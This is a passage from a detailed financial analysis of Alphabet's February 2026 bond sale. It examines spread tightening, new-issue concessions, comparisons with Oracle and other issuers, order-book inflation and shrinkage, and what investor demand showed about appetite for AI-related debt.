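The spread fell by about 25 basis points from the opening terms, which bankers call tightening. On $1.75 billion, that saves Alphabet about $4.4 million a year, or $175 million over the life of the bond. Most of that saving is decades away, so it was worth about $68 million in 2026.

The banks set the coupon at 5.75% and sold the bond for 99.317% of its face value, according to a table of new bonds by Bysouth (2026), of the London broker ADMISI. The discount raised the yield to about 5.79%. With a spread of 95 basis points, that implies 30-year Treasuries were yielding about 4.84%. At the opening spread, the bond would have yielded about 6.04%.

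Based on the same figures, buyers paid about $19.92 billion for all seven bonds. If Alphabet received $19.85 billion, as estimated earlier, the banks' fee was roughly $70 million, or 0.35% of the sale.

A fall of 25 basis points between initial price talk and launch is ordinary. A week earlier, on 2 February, all seven of Oracle's fixed-rate tranches tightened by 30 basis points, according to Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026). On the same day GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, tightened its three tranches by 30, 30 and 32 basis points. The trade news service IFR once counted 19 investment-grade sales in one day, with an average tightening of 31 basis points.

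Banks open with a high spread to draw in early orders, and they usually have a good idea of where they want to finish. Oracle's identical steps on seven bonds of three to 40 years look more like a plan than separate responses to demand for each bond. If Alphabet's banks had opened the 2066 bond at T+130 and still finished at T+95, the spread would have tightened by 35 basis points, but Alphabet would have paid the same.

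A spread that fails to tighten is more informative than one that tightens, because it suggests that orders fell short of the banks' expectations. An unusually high opening spread compared with the borrower's existing bonds is also informative. When Alphabet returned to the dollar market in August 2026, its banks opened at up to 40 basis points above its existing debt, which was more generous than usual, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Alphabet seeking 25 billion bond sale* (2026).

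Bloomberg Law reported the initial price talk only for the 2066 bond, which made up less than 9% of the February sale. No such figures seem to be public for the other six tranches. If they also tightened by 25 basis points, Alphabet would save $50 million a year on the whole sale until the first bonds mature, but that is a guess.

### The new-issue concession

Comparing a new bond with the borrower's existing ones is a better test of its price than the day's tightening. Bankers use the spreads on the existing bonds to estimate fair value, which is the spread at which the new bond should trade. The new-issue concession is the extra spread buyers get above fair value, as compensation for taking a large amount of new debt at short notice.

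Oracle's sale shows how the calculation works. The company already had a bond due in September 2035, which was trading at T+140. Its new ten-year bond would mature five months later, so Informa Connect put fair value slightly higher, at T+145. Oracle paid T+145, so the concession was zero. On the 20-year bond, fair value was T+173 and Oracle paid T+170, a concession of minus three basis points, so buyers accepted a smaller spread than the old bonds implied. The concession averaged minus 0.86 basis points across the seven fixed-rate tranches.

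That second decimal place gives a false impression of precision. The analysts had to adjust for differences in maturity and price. An old bond with a low coupon trades below face value, and investors usually accept a slightly lower spread on it, partly because they could claim the full face value in a bankruptcy. Each adjustment is "a few points", which is as large as most concessions.

Alphabet had plenty of existing bonds for such a comparison. The 2066 bond fell between one due in 2065, which Alphabet sold in spring 2025, and one due in 2075, which it sold in November. A comparison with the 2065 bond would have needed an adjustment for that bond's price, because no bond in the spring sale had a coupon above 5.3% and buyers now wanted a yield of about 5.8%.

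No estimate of Alphabet's concession seems to be public, and the news reports of the sale do not give the spreads at which its older bonds were trading that morning. The spreads from the November sale would be a poor substitute, because three months had passed and Alphabet had since announced its spending plan for 2026.

Market averages give a rough idea of Alphabet's likely concession. Concessions on investment-grade bonds averaged 1.02 basis points in January and 0.89 in the week before the sale, according to Informa Connect's *Brain and Brawn*. They averaged 5.5 in the week after it, according to MNI's *IG US Credit Weekly* (2026), though the two services may calculate the figure differently. A concession of 1 to 5.5 basis points would cost Alphabet $2 million to $11 million a year at first.

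Even a zero concession would not prove that Alphabet borrowed cheaply. Investors who expect a big sale can sell the company's old bonds beforehand, which raises the spread on those bonds and therefore the estimate of fair value. The weekend before its own bond sale, Oracle announced that it planned to raise up to $50 billion of debt and equity in 2026. Alphabet published its spending plan on 4 February, so investors had two full trading days to react before the sale. The concession does not include any rise in spreads during that time.

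### How the bonds traded in the first week

When banks sell a bond too cheaply, its spread tends to tighten once investors start trading it. The spreads on all seven of Alphabet's dollar bonds had tightened by Friday 13 February, the day the sale closed, according to Bysouth. The table gives the spreads in basis points over Treasuries.

| Matures | At the sale, 9 February | 13 February | Change |
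|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 27 | 21.7 | -5.3 |
| 2031 | 43 | 40.3 | -2.7 |
| 2033 | 53 | 50.0 | -3.0 |
| 2036 | 63 | 59.3 | -3.7 |
| 2046 | 75 | 73.8 | -1.2 |
| 2056 | 83 | 82.7 | -0.3 |
| 2066 | 95 | 94.1 | -0.9 |
| Average, weighted by size | 61.7 | 59.2 | -2.5 |

Alphabet would have saved about $5 million a year if it had sold the bonds at the later spreads. That suggests a small concession, mostly on the bonds of ten years or less. Spreads on the three longest bonds hardly moved, so their buyers got very little extra.

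The rest of the market did slightly worse that week. Bysouth lists 16 fixed-rate dollar bonds that eight other investment-grade US companies sold on 10 February, and by that Friday their spreads had widened by one basis point on average. Thermo Fisher's four bonds, sold the same day as Alphabet's, tightened by about two basis points. Alphabet's sterling bonds did worse than its dollar bonds, and the three longest widened by 2.0 to 3.5 basis points.

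Prices rose much more than tighter spreads alone can explain. An investor who paid $993 for $1,000 of the 2066 bond could have sold it on the Friday for about $1,008. Only about $1.40 of that $15 gain came from the tighter spread. The rest came from a fall in Treasury yields that was unrelated to Alphabet and also lifted other long bonds.

### Lower-rated companies paid similar spreads

The next table compares Alphabet with four companies that sold bonds at about the same time. GE Vernova sold its bonds on 2 February, Thermo Fisher on the same day as Alphabet, and Disney and Cencora, a drug wholesaler, on 10 February. S&P ratings are in brackets, and spreads are in basis points over Treasuries. GE Vernova's figures are from Informa Connect and the others from Bysouth.

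| Approximate years to maturity | Alphabet (AA+) | Disney (A) | Thermo Fisher (A-) | Cencora (BBB+) | GE Vernova (BBB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 28 | – | 48 | – |
| 5 | 43 | 40 | 47 | 60 | 45 |
| 7 | 53 | – | 62 | 70 | – |
| 10 | 63 | 58 | 70 | 80 | 65 |
| 20 | 75 | – | 75 | – | – |
| 30 | 83 | – | – | 90 | 78 |
| Size of sale ($bn) | 20.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

S&P rates Disney four steps below Alphabet, Thermo Fisher five and GE Vernova seven. Moody's rates both Disney and Thermo Fisher A2, three steps below Alphabet's Aa2, and does not rate GE Vernova. Fitch rates GE Vernova BBB+, one step higher than S&P does.

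Alphabet nevertheless paid more than Disney on five- and ten-year bonds and more than GE Vernova on 30-year bonds. GE Vernova's credit rating is only one step above the lowest investment grade.

These comparisons make Alphabet's price look worse than it was, because Disney and GE Vernova got unusually good terms. Seven investment-grade US companies sold ten-year bonds on 10 February. Only Disney paid less than Alphabet, and the other six paid between T+80 and T+115. Loews, an insurance group with the same S&P rating as Disney, paid T+80.

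The benefit of Alphabet's rating shrank at longer maturities. Alphabet paid 17 basis points less than Cencora at ten years but only seven less at 30. Investors demanded a spread 20 basis points wider from Alphabet at 30 years than at ten, compared with 13 for GE Vernova and ten for Cencora, which both have weaker credit.

### Why Alphabet's rating did not save it more

Part of the explanation is that spreads were low across the whole market in early 2026. A senior banker quoted by Informa Connect called them historically tight. When a BBB-rated company can borrow for ten years at T+65, a company with a much better rating can't pay much less, because investors rarely accept a yield below that of Treasuries.

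The size of the sale probably raised Alphabet's spreads as well, at least for a few days. To sell $20 billion at once, the banks needed many buyers beyond the investors most eager to lend to Alphabet, and the spread had to be high enough to attract the least eager of those buyers. The peak book of more than $100 billion doesn't rule this out, because many of those orders may have depended on a higher spread.

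This kind of pressure should fade once long-term investors own the bonds, and it seems to have faded at the shorter maturities. Alphabet's ten-year bond went from five basis points above Disney's at sale to about two below it on 13 February, and the gap at five years narrowed from three basis points to one. But at 20 years, Alphabet went from level with Thermo Fisher to almost two basis points above. These are very small movements over a few days, and the result might have been different on another date.

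The most plausible reason for the higher spreads on the long bonds is that investors expected Alphabet to sell more debt, because that expectation outlasts any one sale. Alphabet had last sold dollar bonds only three months earlier, and its spending plan made further sales likely. Many funds limit how much of one company's debt they will own, so those that expect another sale soon have a reason to demand more yield now or to save some of their limit for later. Credit ratings take little account of this effect of future supply.

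Other technology companies were competing for the same buyers. In *Alphabet taps sterling, Swiss franc markets in mega debt deal*, Martin and Vossos (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, would borrow $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025. They wrote that borrowing on this scale had begun to raise concerns about bond valuations. According to Reuters, BofA Securities counted $121 billion of US corporate bonds from the five largest hyperscalers in 2025 and thought their new debt could exceed $300 billion in 2026. On either bank's figures, borrowing would be roughly two and a half times the 2025 total.

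The market for long-dated bonds had the most new supply to absorb. Oracle and Alphabet sold $17.25 billion of bonds with maturities of 20 years or more within eight days, mostly to the limited group of insurers and pension funds that want such debt. Investors also had reason to expect more supply, because on the Friday before Alphabet's sale, Amazon registered to sell debt and Informa Connect reported rumours of another large deal.

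Doubts about AI itself would produce much the same pattern, since they matter far more to buyers of a 40-year bond than to buyers of a three-year one. Alphabet's three-year spread was slightly below Disney's, so few buyers can have been worried about the next few years. In some cases, investors clearly did treat AI borrowers differently from others. Oracle paid T+145 on ten-year debt the same day that GE Vernova, with the same S&P rating, paid T+65.

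But Oracle's finances are far weaker than Alphabet's, and two of its three rating agencies had warned that they might downgrade it. Informa Connect thought bond investors were not yet taking the doubts about AI spending very seriously. Spreads alone can't show how much of Alphabet's extra yield came from these doubts and how much from expected bond supply, because the same spending plan causes both.

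GE Vernova is the least reliable comparison. Its sale came a week earlier, before a bad few days for software shares, when the spreads on Oracle's new long bonds widened by 15 to 20 basis points. It also sold its 30-year bond at 97.2% of face value, compared with 99.7% for Alphabet's, and a lower price usually goes with a slightly lower spread.

GE Vernova's bonds also had several attractions that Alphabet's did not. Both agencies that rate the company had signalled that an upgrade was more likely than a downgrade. Its bonds have the change-of-control protection that Alphabet's lack. And because this was GE Vernova's first bond sale, investors who wanted its debt had no older bonds to buy. Together these differences could easily explain why Alphabet paid five basis points more at 30 years, but not why Disney paid less than Alphabet at ten years or why Thermo Fisher paid the same at 20.

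The sums are small for Alphabet. If it had paid Disney's spreads at five and ten years and GE Vernova's at 30, it would have saved about $5 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the interest on the seven bonds.

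## How large was the order book, and what does it measure?

Orders for Alphabet's dollar bonds passed $100 billion at their peak, about five times the $20 billion the company sold. The order book was one of the largest ever for a corporate bond sale, though not the record. The peak total overstates how much investors wanted to own, because they could cancel orders when the spread fell and many probably asked for more bonds than they wanted.

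### The published figures

Martin and Vossos, reporting for Bloomberg on 10 February, described $100 billion as the order book's peak. Reuters gave the same figure three days later without specifying whether it meant the peak or the final book. Neither outlet published an exact total.

MarketMinute's *AI Arms Race Triggers Record Demand* (2026), a commentary on a local newspaper's website, puts the order book's peak at about $110 billion. The article gives the correct size, coupon and spread for the ten-year bond, so this figure may be right too. But it cites no source for the figure, so "more than $100 billion" is safer.

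The Next Web reported that orders for Alphabet's next dollar bond sale, in August, peaked at about $115 billion, and ranked that order book behind only Oracle's and Amazon's in 2026. The February peak must therefore have been lower, which puts the peak cover ratio (peak orders divided by bonds sold) between 5 and 5.75. The ratio also depends on how much the borrower decides to sell. If Alphabet had sold only the $15 billion mentioned in early press reports, the same orders would have covered the sale at least 6.7 times.

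The final order book, after the spreads came down, does not seem to be public, and neither does the split of orders among the seven bonds. This is normal in the United States. *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022) explains that American banks usually share order-book figures only by word of mouth, because publishing them would mean registering the information with the regulator and adding it to the offering documents. In Europe, banks normally announce the final book shortly after pricing.

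A chart by the Japanese bank MUFG (2026) ranks the nine largest final books for investment-grade dollar bond sales up to 11 March 2026. The smallest, for a Verizon sale, was $101 billion. Alphabet's February sale is not on the chart, although MUFG included it in a separate list of the largest recent deals. Unless MUFG lacked the figure, Alphabet's final book was no more than about $101 billion.

### Was it a record?

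The February 2026 sale was Alphabet's largest dollar bond sale, but other companies had drawn more orders. Bloomberg Law called the order book "one of the biggest" of all time. Alphabet's sterling sale the next day drew more orders than any earlier sterling bond except the British government's, according to 9fin's *Alphabet century sterling steals spotlight in triple currency spree*.

The table compares Alphabet's dollar sale with five others, in billions of dollars. The peak order book for Oracle comes from Informa Connect, and those for Meta and CVS come from Bloomberg's *Meta's Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Amazon's peak is the figure that circulated in the press. The final order book figures come from MUFG.

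| Borrower | Date | Sale | Peak book | Final book | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | February 2026 | 25 | 129 | 109 | 4.3 |
| Amazon | March 2026 | 37 | about 126 | 119 | 3.2 |
| Meta | October 2025 | 30 | 125 | 116 | 3.9 |
| CVS Health | 2018 | 40 | 120 | 113 | 2.8 |
| Mars | 2025 | 26 | – | 114 | 4.4 |
| Alphabet | February 2026 | 20 | 100–115 | – | – |

On 9 February 2026, Alphabet's peak order book was probably the fifth largest at best. Oracle, Meta and CVS had all reached higher peaks. Mars ended with $114 billion of orders, and its peak was presumably higher. AB InBev, Warner Bros and Verizon (twice) had also finished earlier sales with more than $100 billion of orders.

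Which sale had the "largest order book ever" depends on whether one counts peak or final orders. Oracle has the highest peak but only the fifth-largest final book. Amazon took the record for final books from Meta in March. News reports don't always distinguish between the two. Bloomberg published Meta's $125 billion figure at 12:25 p.m. in New York, when the size of the sale was still "at least $25 billion", so it can't have been final.

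Rankings by total orders also favour companies that sell a lot of bonds. GE Vernova raised $2.6 billion on the same day as Oracle, and its final order book of $21.35 billion would not appear in any such ranking. But that book was 8.2 times the size of the sale, almost twice Oracle's ratio.

### Why investors ask for more than they want

Suppose a fund wants $20 million of one of Alphabet's bonds and expects the banks to fill a fifth of every order. An order for $20 million would get it only $4 million, so it orders $100 million. If its guess is right, it gets the $20 million it wanted. The order book overstates the fund's demand by $80 million.

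Suppose 1,000 funds each want $20 million of bonds and all reason this way. Together they want $20 billion, the amount Alphabet is selling, but they order $100 billion. The banks can fill a fifth of each order, as every fund expected. If the funds had expected to receive a tenth, they would each have ordered $200 million. The book would have reached $200 billion, and each fund would still have received $20 million. In this example, the size of the book depends entirely on how much investors expect the banks to cut their orders.

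Alphabet's book surely contained both inflated orders and orders for the amount investors wanted. If half of a $100 billion book came from orders inflated fivefold, real demand would be $60 billion. If four fifths did, real demand would be $36 billion. Nobody has published the proportions for Alphabet, and even its banks could only have guessed at them.

By inflating its order, the fund risks receiving $60 million or even the full $100 million if other investors drop out. It can't refuse the bonds, so it would have to sell the excess just when buyers are scarce. In the European market that Krebbers and colleagues describe, investors may change their orders while the book is open, but the orders are firm once it closes. Anyone who backs out after that breaks a contract and may lose access to later sales. Only the final book therefore consists of commitments to buy at the final spread, because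 investors can still withdraw from a peak book.

Investors who expect the deepest cuts have the most reason to inflate their orders. GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie*, a 2019 opinion column about the first bond sale by the oil company Saudi Aramco, mainly blamed hedge funds for inflated orders. Banks know that these funds often resell bonds quickly, so the banks fill only a small part of the funds' orders. A fund that received 5% of its last order then asks for 20 times what it wants. Inflating orders has been illegal in the European Union since July 2016, but the columnist thought regulators would find it extremely hard to prove that an investor did not want its full order.

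The column also described how inflated orders can backfire. Uzbekistan's first international bonds, two issues totalling $1 billion, drew $8.5 billion of orders, including up to $300 million from one investor. By the next day, both bonds had fallen by 0.7% of face value. Banks could respond to inflated orders by filling them in full, but investors would then sell the bonds they hadn't really wanted, which would hurt the borrower.

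The column is good evidence that people in the market consider inflated orders common, but weak evidence about Alphabet, because its examples are governments and first-time borrowers. It also doesn't estimate how much of a typical book is inflated.

### Oracle's order book, bond by bond

Oracle's sale on 2 February 2026 shows how a large book shrinks during the day. As the banks lowered the spreads, orders fell from $129.45 billion to $108.64 billion, or by 16%. Informa Connect published the totals for each bond, in billions of dollars:

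| Bond | Amount sold | Initial and final spread | Peak book | Final book | Orders lost | Peak cover ratio | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year, floating rate | 0.50 | – | 2.80 | 2.10 | 25% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 3-year | 3.00 | 125 → 95 | 12.20 | 12.05 | 1% | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 5-year | 3.50 | 145 → 115 | 15.75 | 14.27 | 9% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 7-year | 3.00 | 160 → 130 | 16.60 | 13.65 | 18% | 5.5 | 4.6 |
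| 10-year | 5.00 | 175 → 145 | 25.40 | 23.00 | 9% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 20-year | 2.25 | 200 → 170 | 15.10 | 10.30 | 32% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 30-year | 5.00 | 210 → 180 | 24.20 | 20.50 | 15% | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 40-year | 2.75 | 225 → 195 | 17.40 | 12.77 | 27% | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Total | 25.00 | | 129.45 | 108.64 | 16% | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The 20-, 30- and 40-year bonds accounted for 44% of the orders at the peak but 63% of the orders lost afterwards. One likely reason is that investors give up the 30 basis points every year until maturity, so the loss is much larger on a long bond. In present value, the cut cost buyers about $8 per $1,000 of the three-year bond and about $40 per $1,000 of the 40-year bond.

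Investors who planned to resell may also have preferred the longer bonds, whose prices rise more when spreads tighten. These investors have little reason to keep their orders once the banks have removed most of the expected profit. But the 30-year bond lost a smaller share of its orders than the seven-year bond.

Cover ratios ranged from 4.1 to 6.7 at the peak, but every bond finished between 4.0 and 4.6. Oracle probably evened them out by selling more of the bonds with larger books, since borrowers don't fix the size of each bond until launch. If so, a single bond's final ratio is a poor measure of its popularity. The amount ordered is more useful, and by that measure the ten-year bond was the most popular, with $23 billion of final orders.

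For Alphabet, only the equivalent of the first column is public. Its 2066 bond had a cut of about 25 basis points, close to Oracle's 30, so it may also have lost a larger share of its orders than Alphabet's shorter bonds did.

### How much Alphabet's book may have shrunk

Oracle lost few orders by that month's standards. The next table covers eight other investment-grade sales for which both totals are public, again in billions of dollars. The figures for the 5 February sales come from Credit Flow Research's *CFR CREDIT CLOSE* (2026), and those for the 17 February sales come from its analyst Jiang (2026). The banks lowered the spreads on each sale by roughly 20 to 30 basis points.

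| Borrower | Date | Sale | Peak book | Final book | Orders lost | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS (bank) | 5 February | 5.25 | 16.75 | 12.95 | 23% | 2.5 |
| Mizuho (bank) | 5 February | 1.80 | 12.40 | 7.20 | 42% | 4.0 |
| MPLX (pipelines) | 5 February | 1.50 | 7.10 | 4.10 | 42% | 2.7 |
| Hercules Capital (lender) | 5 February | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 17% | 1.6 |
| Amgen (medicines) | 17 February | 4.00 | 25.80 | 19.10 | 26% | 4.8 |
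| Howmet (aircraft parts) | 17 February | 1.20 | 8.85 | 6.40 | 28% | 5.3 |
| Eastman (chemicals) | 17 February | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 22% | 2.3 |
| Camden (apartments) | 17 February | 0.60 | 1.95 | 1.45 | 26% | 2.4 |

The median loss was about a quarter. Alphabet's cover ratio was also less unusual than its total orders. Howmet, which S&P rates BBB+, still had orders for 5.3 times the bonds it was selling after the final spread was set. Alphabet's ratio may have been no higher than that even at its peak.

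Hotchkiss and colleagues measured the same kind of shrinkage in 2,955 investment-grade dollar bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023, using each bond's peak and final order books. They divided the percentage fall in orders by the fall in the spread to measure demand elasticity, or how strongly orders respond to the yield on offer. The average was 79, which means that a one-basis-point cut in the spread removed about 0.79% of the orders. The figure for Oracle's whole sale was about 54.

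At the average rate, a cut of 25 basis points would remove about 20% of an order book. This is only a rough guide for Alphabet's sale, because the size of the cut is public for only one of the seven bonds. The table gives estimates of Alphabet's final book, based on a peak of $100 billion to $115 billion.

| Assumed loss of orders | Final book ($bn) | Final cover ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as for Amazon and CVS | 94–108 | 4.7–5.4 |
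| 16%, as for Oracle | 84–97 | 4.2–4.8 |
| 20%, average rate in Hotchkiss and colleagues | 80–92 | 4.0–4.6 |
| 25%, typical of the eight sales above | 75–86 | 3.8–4.3 |

MUFG's chart probably rules out anything much above $101 billion, so the final book was most likely between $75 billion and $100 billion. The upper half of that range looks more plausible. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that orders for larger bonds respond less to a change in spread, and the biggest sales of recent years fit this. Orders for the Amazon, Meta and CVS sales each fell only about 6% or 7% from their peak, although the peak and final figures come from different sources.

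### Why banks want a large book

A large order book can reflect the banks' caution as well as investors' enthusiasm. Banks want spare orders in case some investors withdraw, but they may have to offer a higher spread to attract those orders, which raises the borrower's interest costs.

Hotchkiss and colleagues argue that the number of spare orders banks need depends on how elastic demand is. When demand is elastic, a slightly higher yield attracts many more buyers, so an unexpected withdrawal does little damage to the price. If demand is inelastic, even a small amount of selling can push the new bond below its issue price, so the banks want more spare orders. The data fit this argument, since the banks opened with lower spreads and had smaller peak and final books where elasticity was high.

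The most striking example is the Covid-19 crisis, when books were exceptionally large compared with the amounts on sale, yet elasticity was low and borrowers were selling their bonds unusually cheaply. On this account, the banks were building a bigger reserve because conditions were dangerous, and someone who looked only at cover ratios would have thought the market was thriving.

Elasticity is also linked to what borrowers pay. In this sample, the rise in a new bond's price after the sale cost the average borrower about $2 million on a bond of $859 million. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in elasticity was associated with a smaller rise, worth about $920,000 on the average bond. The result held after they controlled for how far the banks had lowered the spread and for the book's peak size.

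Some unobserved feature of a bond, such as good news about the borrower, might explain both its elasticity and its price. To address this, Hotchkiss and colleagues also predicted each bond's elasticity from that of other companies' bonds sold on the same day, which should reflect general investor mood. The result was similar. They still had to take investors' orders at face value. If investors inflate their orders at the start and remove the excess when the spread falls, real demand is less sensitive to yield than the measure suggests.

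Alphabet's banks may have wanted a large reserve of orders just because the sale was so large, even though spreads were very low in February 2026, unlike in the Covid-19 crisis. Alphabet was selling $20 billion of debt, and demand for large bonds tends to be less elastic.

### Investors who plan to sell at once

Orders from investors who plan to flip their bonds also inflate the book, because these investors do not intend to lend to the company for long. *Corporate Bond Flipping* (Nikolova and Wang, 2022) studied flipping using trades by 998 insurance groups in 8,004 investment-grade bonds sold between 2002 and 2018. Insurers must report every trade to their regulators, including the dealer's name, so Nikolova and Wang could follow each bond from the sale to the first resale.

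At least one insurer resold bonds within two days in 62% of the bond sales, but on average insurers resold only 6% of what they had received. Most either kept everything or resold everything, and those that resold tended to be large insurers that trade often.

Hedge funds and other investors don't publish such records, so Nikolova and Wang used total sales by all customers to estimate an upper limit on flipping. The limit was 9% of the bonds in an average offering, including bonds that changed hands more than once. For Alphabet, 9% would be $1.8 billion. For comparison, earlier researchers had found that investors flip about 15% of the shares they receive when a company first goes public.

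These percentages may greatly understate flippers' share of the order book, because banks try to give them few bonds. If flippers placed $30 billion of the orders in a $100 billion book and the banks filled 5% of each of those orders, the flippers would receive $1.5 billion of bonds. That is 7.5% of a $20 billion sale, compared with 30% of the orders, so a heavily inflated book can be followed by little flipping.

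Insurers behave as if they expect banks to punish flipping. They sold only 35% of their flipped bonds to the banks that had run the sale, even though those banks paid better prices than other dealers. In other cases where insurers resold bonds within two days of buying them, they sold 76% back to the dealer that had supplied them. Their caution seems justified, because insurers that flipped more of a bank's bonds received less profitable allocations from it the following year.

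Heavy demand can itself cause some flipping. Many investors have a minimum size for a holding, and Nikolova and Wang found evidence that they sell when they receive less than that. A fund that wanted the full $20 million of Alphabet bonds it ordered but received only $4 million might sell them because the position was too small to keep. It would then look like a flipper in the data.

### What a large book does for the borrower

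Even an inflated order book can be useful to a company. Krebbers and colleagues studied 1,846 investment-grade euro bonds that 408 western European companies sold between 2001 and 2020. They chose euro bonds because banks publish the final books for more than 90% of them, and they checked the published figures against a large investment bank's private records.

Companies with larger order books paid lower spreads relative to those on their existing bonds. They also tended to issue bonds again sooner. Alphabet's return to the dollar market in August fits this pattern, but it would probably have returned anyway to fund its spending plan.

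Orders rose with the spread on offer, which may help to explain why Oracle, whose ten-year spread was more than twice Alphabet's, attracted more orders than Alphabet. At a given spread, however, investors ordered less from heavily indebted companies.

Krebbers and colleagues also found smaller books for companies selling their first bonds and for those that sell very often. Investors know less about a new borrower, and another bond from a frequent one does little to diversify their holdings. Alphabet was selling dollar bonds for the third time in less than a year, so its $100 billion order book is somewhat more impressive than one of the same size for a company that rarely borrows. But these findings are averages from a different market, and individual sales can differ from them. GE Vernova's first bond sale, in February, had a far higher cover ratio than Oracle's.

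### Does it matter if the book shrinks?

GlobalCapital's *Don't fear attrition, watch the spread* argued in late summer 2026 that a shrinking book is nearly always harmless. Banks deliberately open with a generous spread, so they should expect to lose orders when they lower it. If half the investors leave, the borrower may have driven a hard bargain, or the opening spread may have been far too generous. The article concluded that trading in the secondary market after the sale is a more accurate guide to whether the price was right.

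The article cited recent European sales as evidence. AstraZeneca had €8.4 billion of orders for €2.55 billion of bonds when its banks announced guidance, but its order book then shrank by 44%. Swisscom's shrank by 51% and East Japan Railway's by 52%. All three still had more orders than bonds, and the spreads on most such deals moved by only a basis point or two afterwards.

Some of the weakest sales, by contrast, lost few orders. The Polish bank PKO lost only 28%, but the remaining orders totaled €700 million, and it had to cut its sale from €750 million to €500 million. The French bank BFCM lost 9%, after taking three and a half hours to collect less than €1 billion. These examples all come from one region over a few weeks when spreads were steady, so they don't establish what happens to a bond whose order book has shrunk when the market worsens.

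Alphabet's dollar sale passes GlobalCapital's test, whatever the final book was, since the spreads on all seven bonds tightened slightly in the first week.

Oracle's bonds did less well, despite having the largest peak book on record. Its 40-year bond still had $12.77 billion of orders at the final spread of T+195, for $2.75 billion of bonds, so about $10 billion of orders went unfilled. A few days later, software shares fell and the spreads on Oracle's long bonds widened. Investors with unfilled orders could then buy the same bond at a higher yield, but too few did to hold the spread down. Some had presumably changed their minds about Oracle, and others may never have wanted as many bonds as they ordered.

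## What did the demand show about appetite for AI-related debt?

Investors had plenty of money for investment-grade bonds in February 2026 and readily lent it to companies spending heavily on AI, but at very different spreads. Oracle sold bonds with the same range of maturities a week before Alphabet and paid spreads 68 to 100 basis points higher, although the two order books looked similar. The demand for Alphabet's bonds is therefore good evidence of confidence in Alphabet but fairly weak evidence of confidence in AI spending.

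### Three explanations for the orders

Some commentators thought investors were backing AI itself. *Alphabet sells bonds worth $20 billion to fund AI spending* (Kachwala, 2026) quoted Lale Akoner, a market analyst at the trading platform eToro, who said investors were willing "to take on very long-dated risk tied to AI investment", at least for now. Akoner was referring to the planned 100-year sterling bond, not the dollar bonds. *Alphabet set to raise almost US$32 bil debt in intense AI race* (Martin and Vossos, 2026) described credit markets' "huge appetite" to fund the technology companies' plans. If this explanation is right, a company that borrows for data centres should pay about as much interest as any other company with a similar credit rating, even on a 40-year bond.

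Others thought investors were buying Alphabet's credit and cared little how it spent the money. Axios' *Big Tech bets big on bonds* (2026) said bond investors considered the big technology companies almost as safe as governments. In December 2025, Vishwas Patkar, head of US corporate credit strategy at Morgan Stanley, had similarly called the hyperscalers some of the highest-rated companies in the history of the credit market and said their borrowing did not necessarily add credit risk, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported. On this view, spreads should depend on each borrower's finances, so a weak AI borrower should pay far more than a strong one.

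Investors may simply have had cash to place and too few bonds to buy. After Oracle's sale, a senior banker told Informa Connect that there was "a lot of liquidity out there looking for a home". Hans Mikkelsen, a credit strategist at TD Securities, wrote in December that high yields had created excess demand for corporate bonds and kept spreads "artificially tight", though he expected this to end in 2026. If cash was the main cause, borrowers with no connection to AI should also have had large order books and low spreads.

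These explanations can all be partly true. A fund may buy bonds because its clients have sent it money, and choose Alphabet's because of their credit rating.

### Alphabet beside Oracle

Oracle is the best available comparison because it was also borrowing for AI data centres, at almost the same time and with the same maturities. Oracle's finances are much weaker than Alphabet's. Moody's rates it Baa2, six steps below Alphabet, and S&P rates it BBB, seven steps below. The table gives the final spreads over Treasuries in basis points, from MNI for Alphabet and Informa Connect for Oracle.

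| Approximate years to maturity | Alphabet, 9 February | Oracle, 2 February | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 68 |
| 5 | 43 | 115 | 72 |
| 7 | 53 | 130 | 77 |
| 10 | 63 | 145 | 82 |
| 20 | 75 | 170 | 95 |
| 30 | 83 | 180 | 97 |
| 40 | 95 | 195 | 100 |

If Alphabet had paid Oracle's spreads, its seven bonds would have cost about $167 million more a year. The gap was probably wider on the day Alphabet sold its bonds, because spreads on Oracle's new long bonds had risen 15 to 20 basis points by then.

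The gap between Oracle's and Alphabet's spreads grows with each maturity from three years to 40. A spread is roughly the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors would lose in a default. If investors expected to lose 60%, a gap of 68 basis points would mean that Oracle was about 1.1 percentage points more likely than Alphabet to default in a given year, and a gap of 100 would mean about 1.7 points. These figures overstate the difference, since part of the spread pays investors for price swings and for the prospect of more Oracle bonds. But they suggest that buyers worried more about Oracle's distant future, when its AI investments will have paid off or failed, than about the next three years.

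This suggests that investors were not simply backing AI. If they had been confident that the spending would pay off, they would have had little reason to charge Oracle so much more for lending over the period when the returns should arrive.

Credit ratings do not explain the gap either, since GE Vernova has the same S&P rating as Oracle but paid nearly the same spreads as Alphabet. Even allowing for GE Vernova's unusually good terms, buyers evidently considered Oracle's plans and debts as well as its rating.

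IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle's market access* (2026) put Oracle's debt at almost $133 billion after its own bond sale and cited analysts who thought it could approach $300 billion by the end of the decade. Much of the new borrowing was to build data centres for a few large customers, especially OpenAI, which had signed a $300 billion contract. Oracle has to pay for the buildings and chips years before that contract brings in much revenue, and OpenAI may not be able to pay. Banks were also struggling to sell on $38 billion of loans for two data centres that Oracle would use.

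The timing of losses on Oracle's bonds suggests that investors were charging the company for its AI commitments rather than for its heavy borrowing in the 2010s, which paid for acquisitions and share buybacks. Buyers of the $18 billion of bonds that Oracle sold in September 2025 had lost more than $1 billion on paper within about four months, according to IFR. The debts from the 2010s were no larger in February than in September, but investors had learned a good deal about Oracle's AI commitments. One group of bondholders sued, alleging that Oracle had misled them about how much it would need to borrow for the OpenAI contract.

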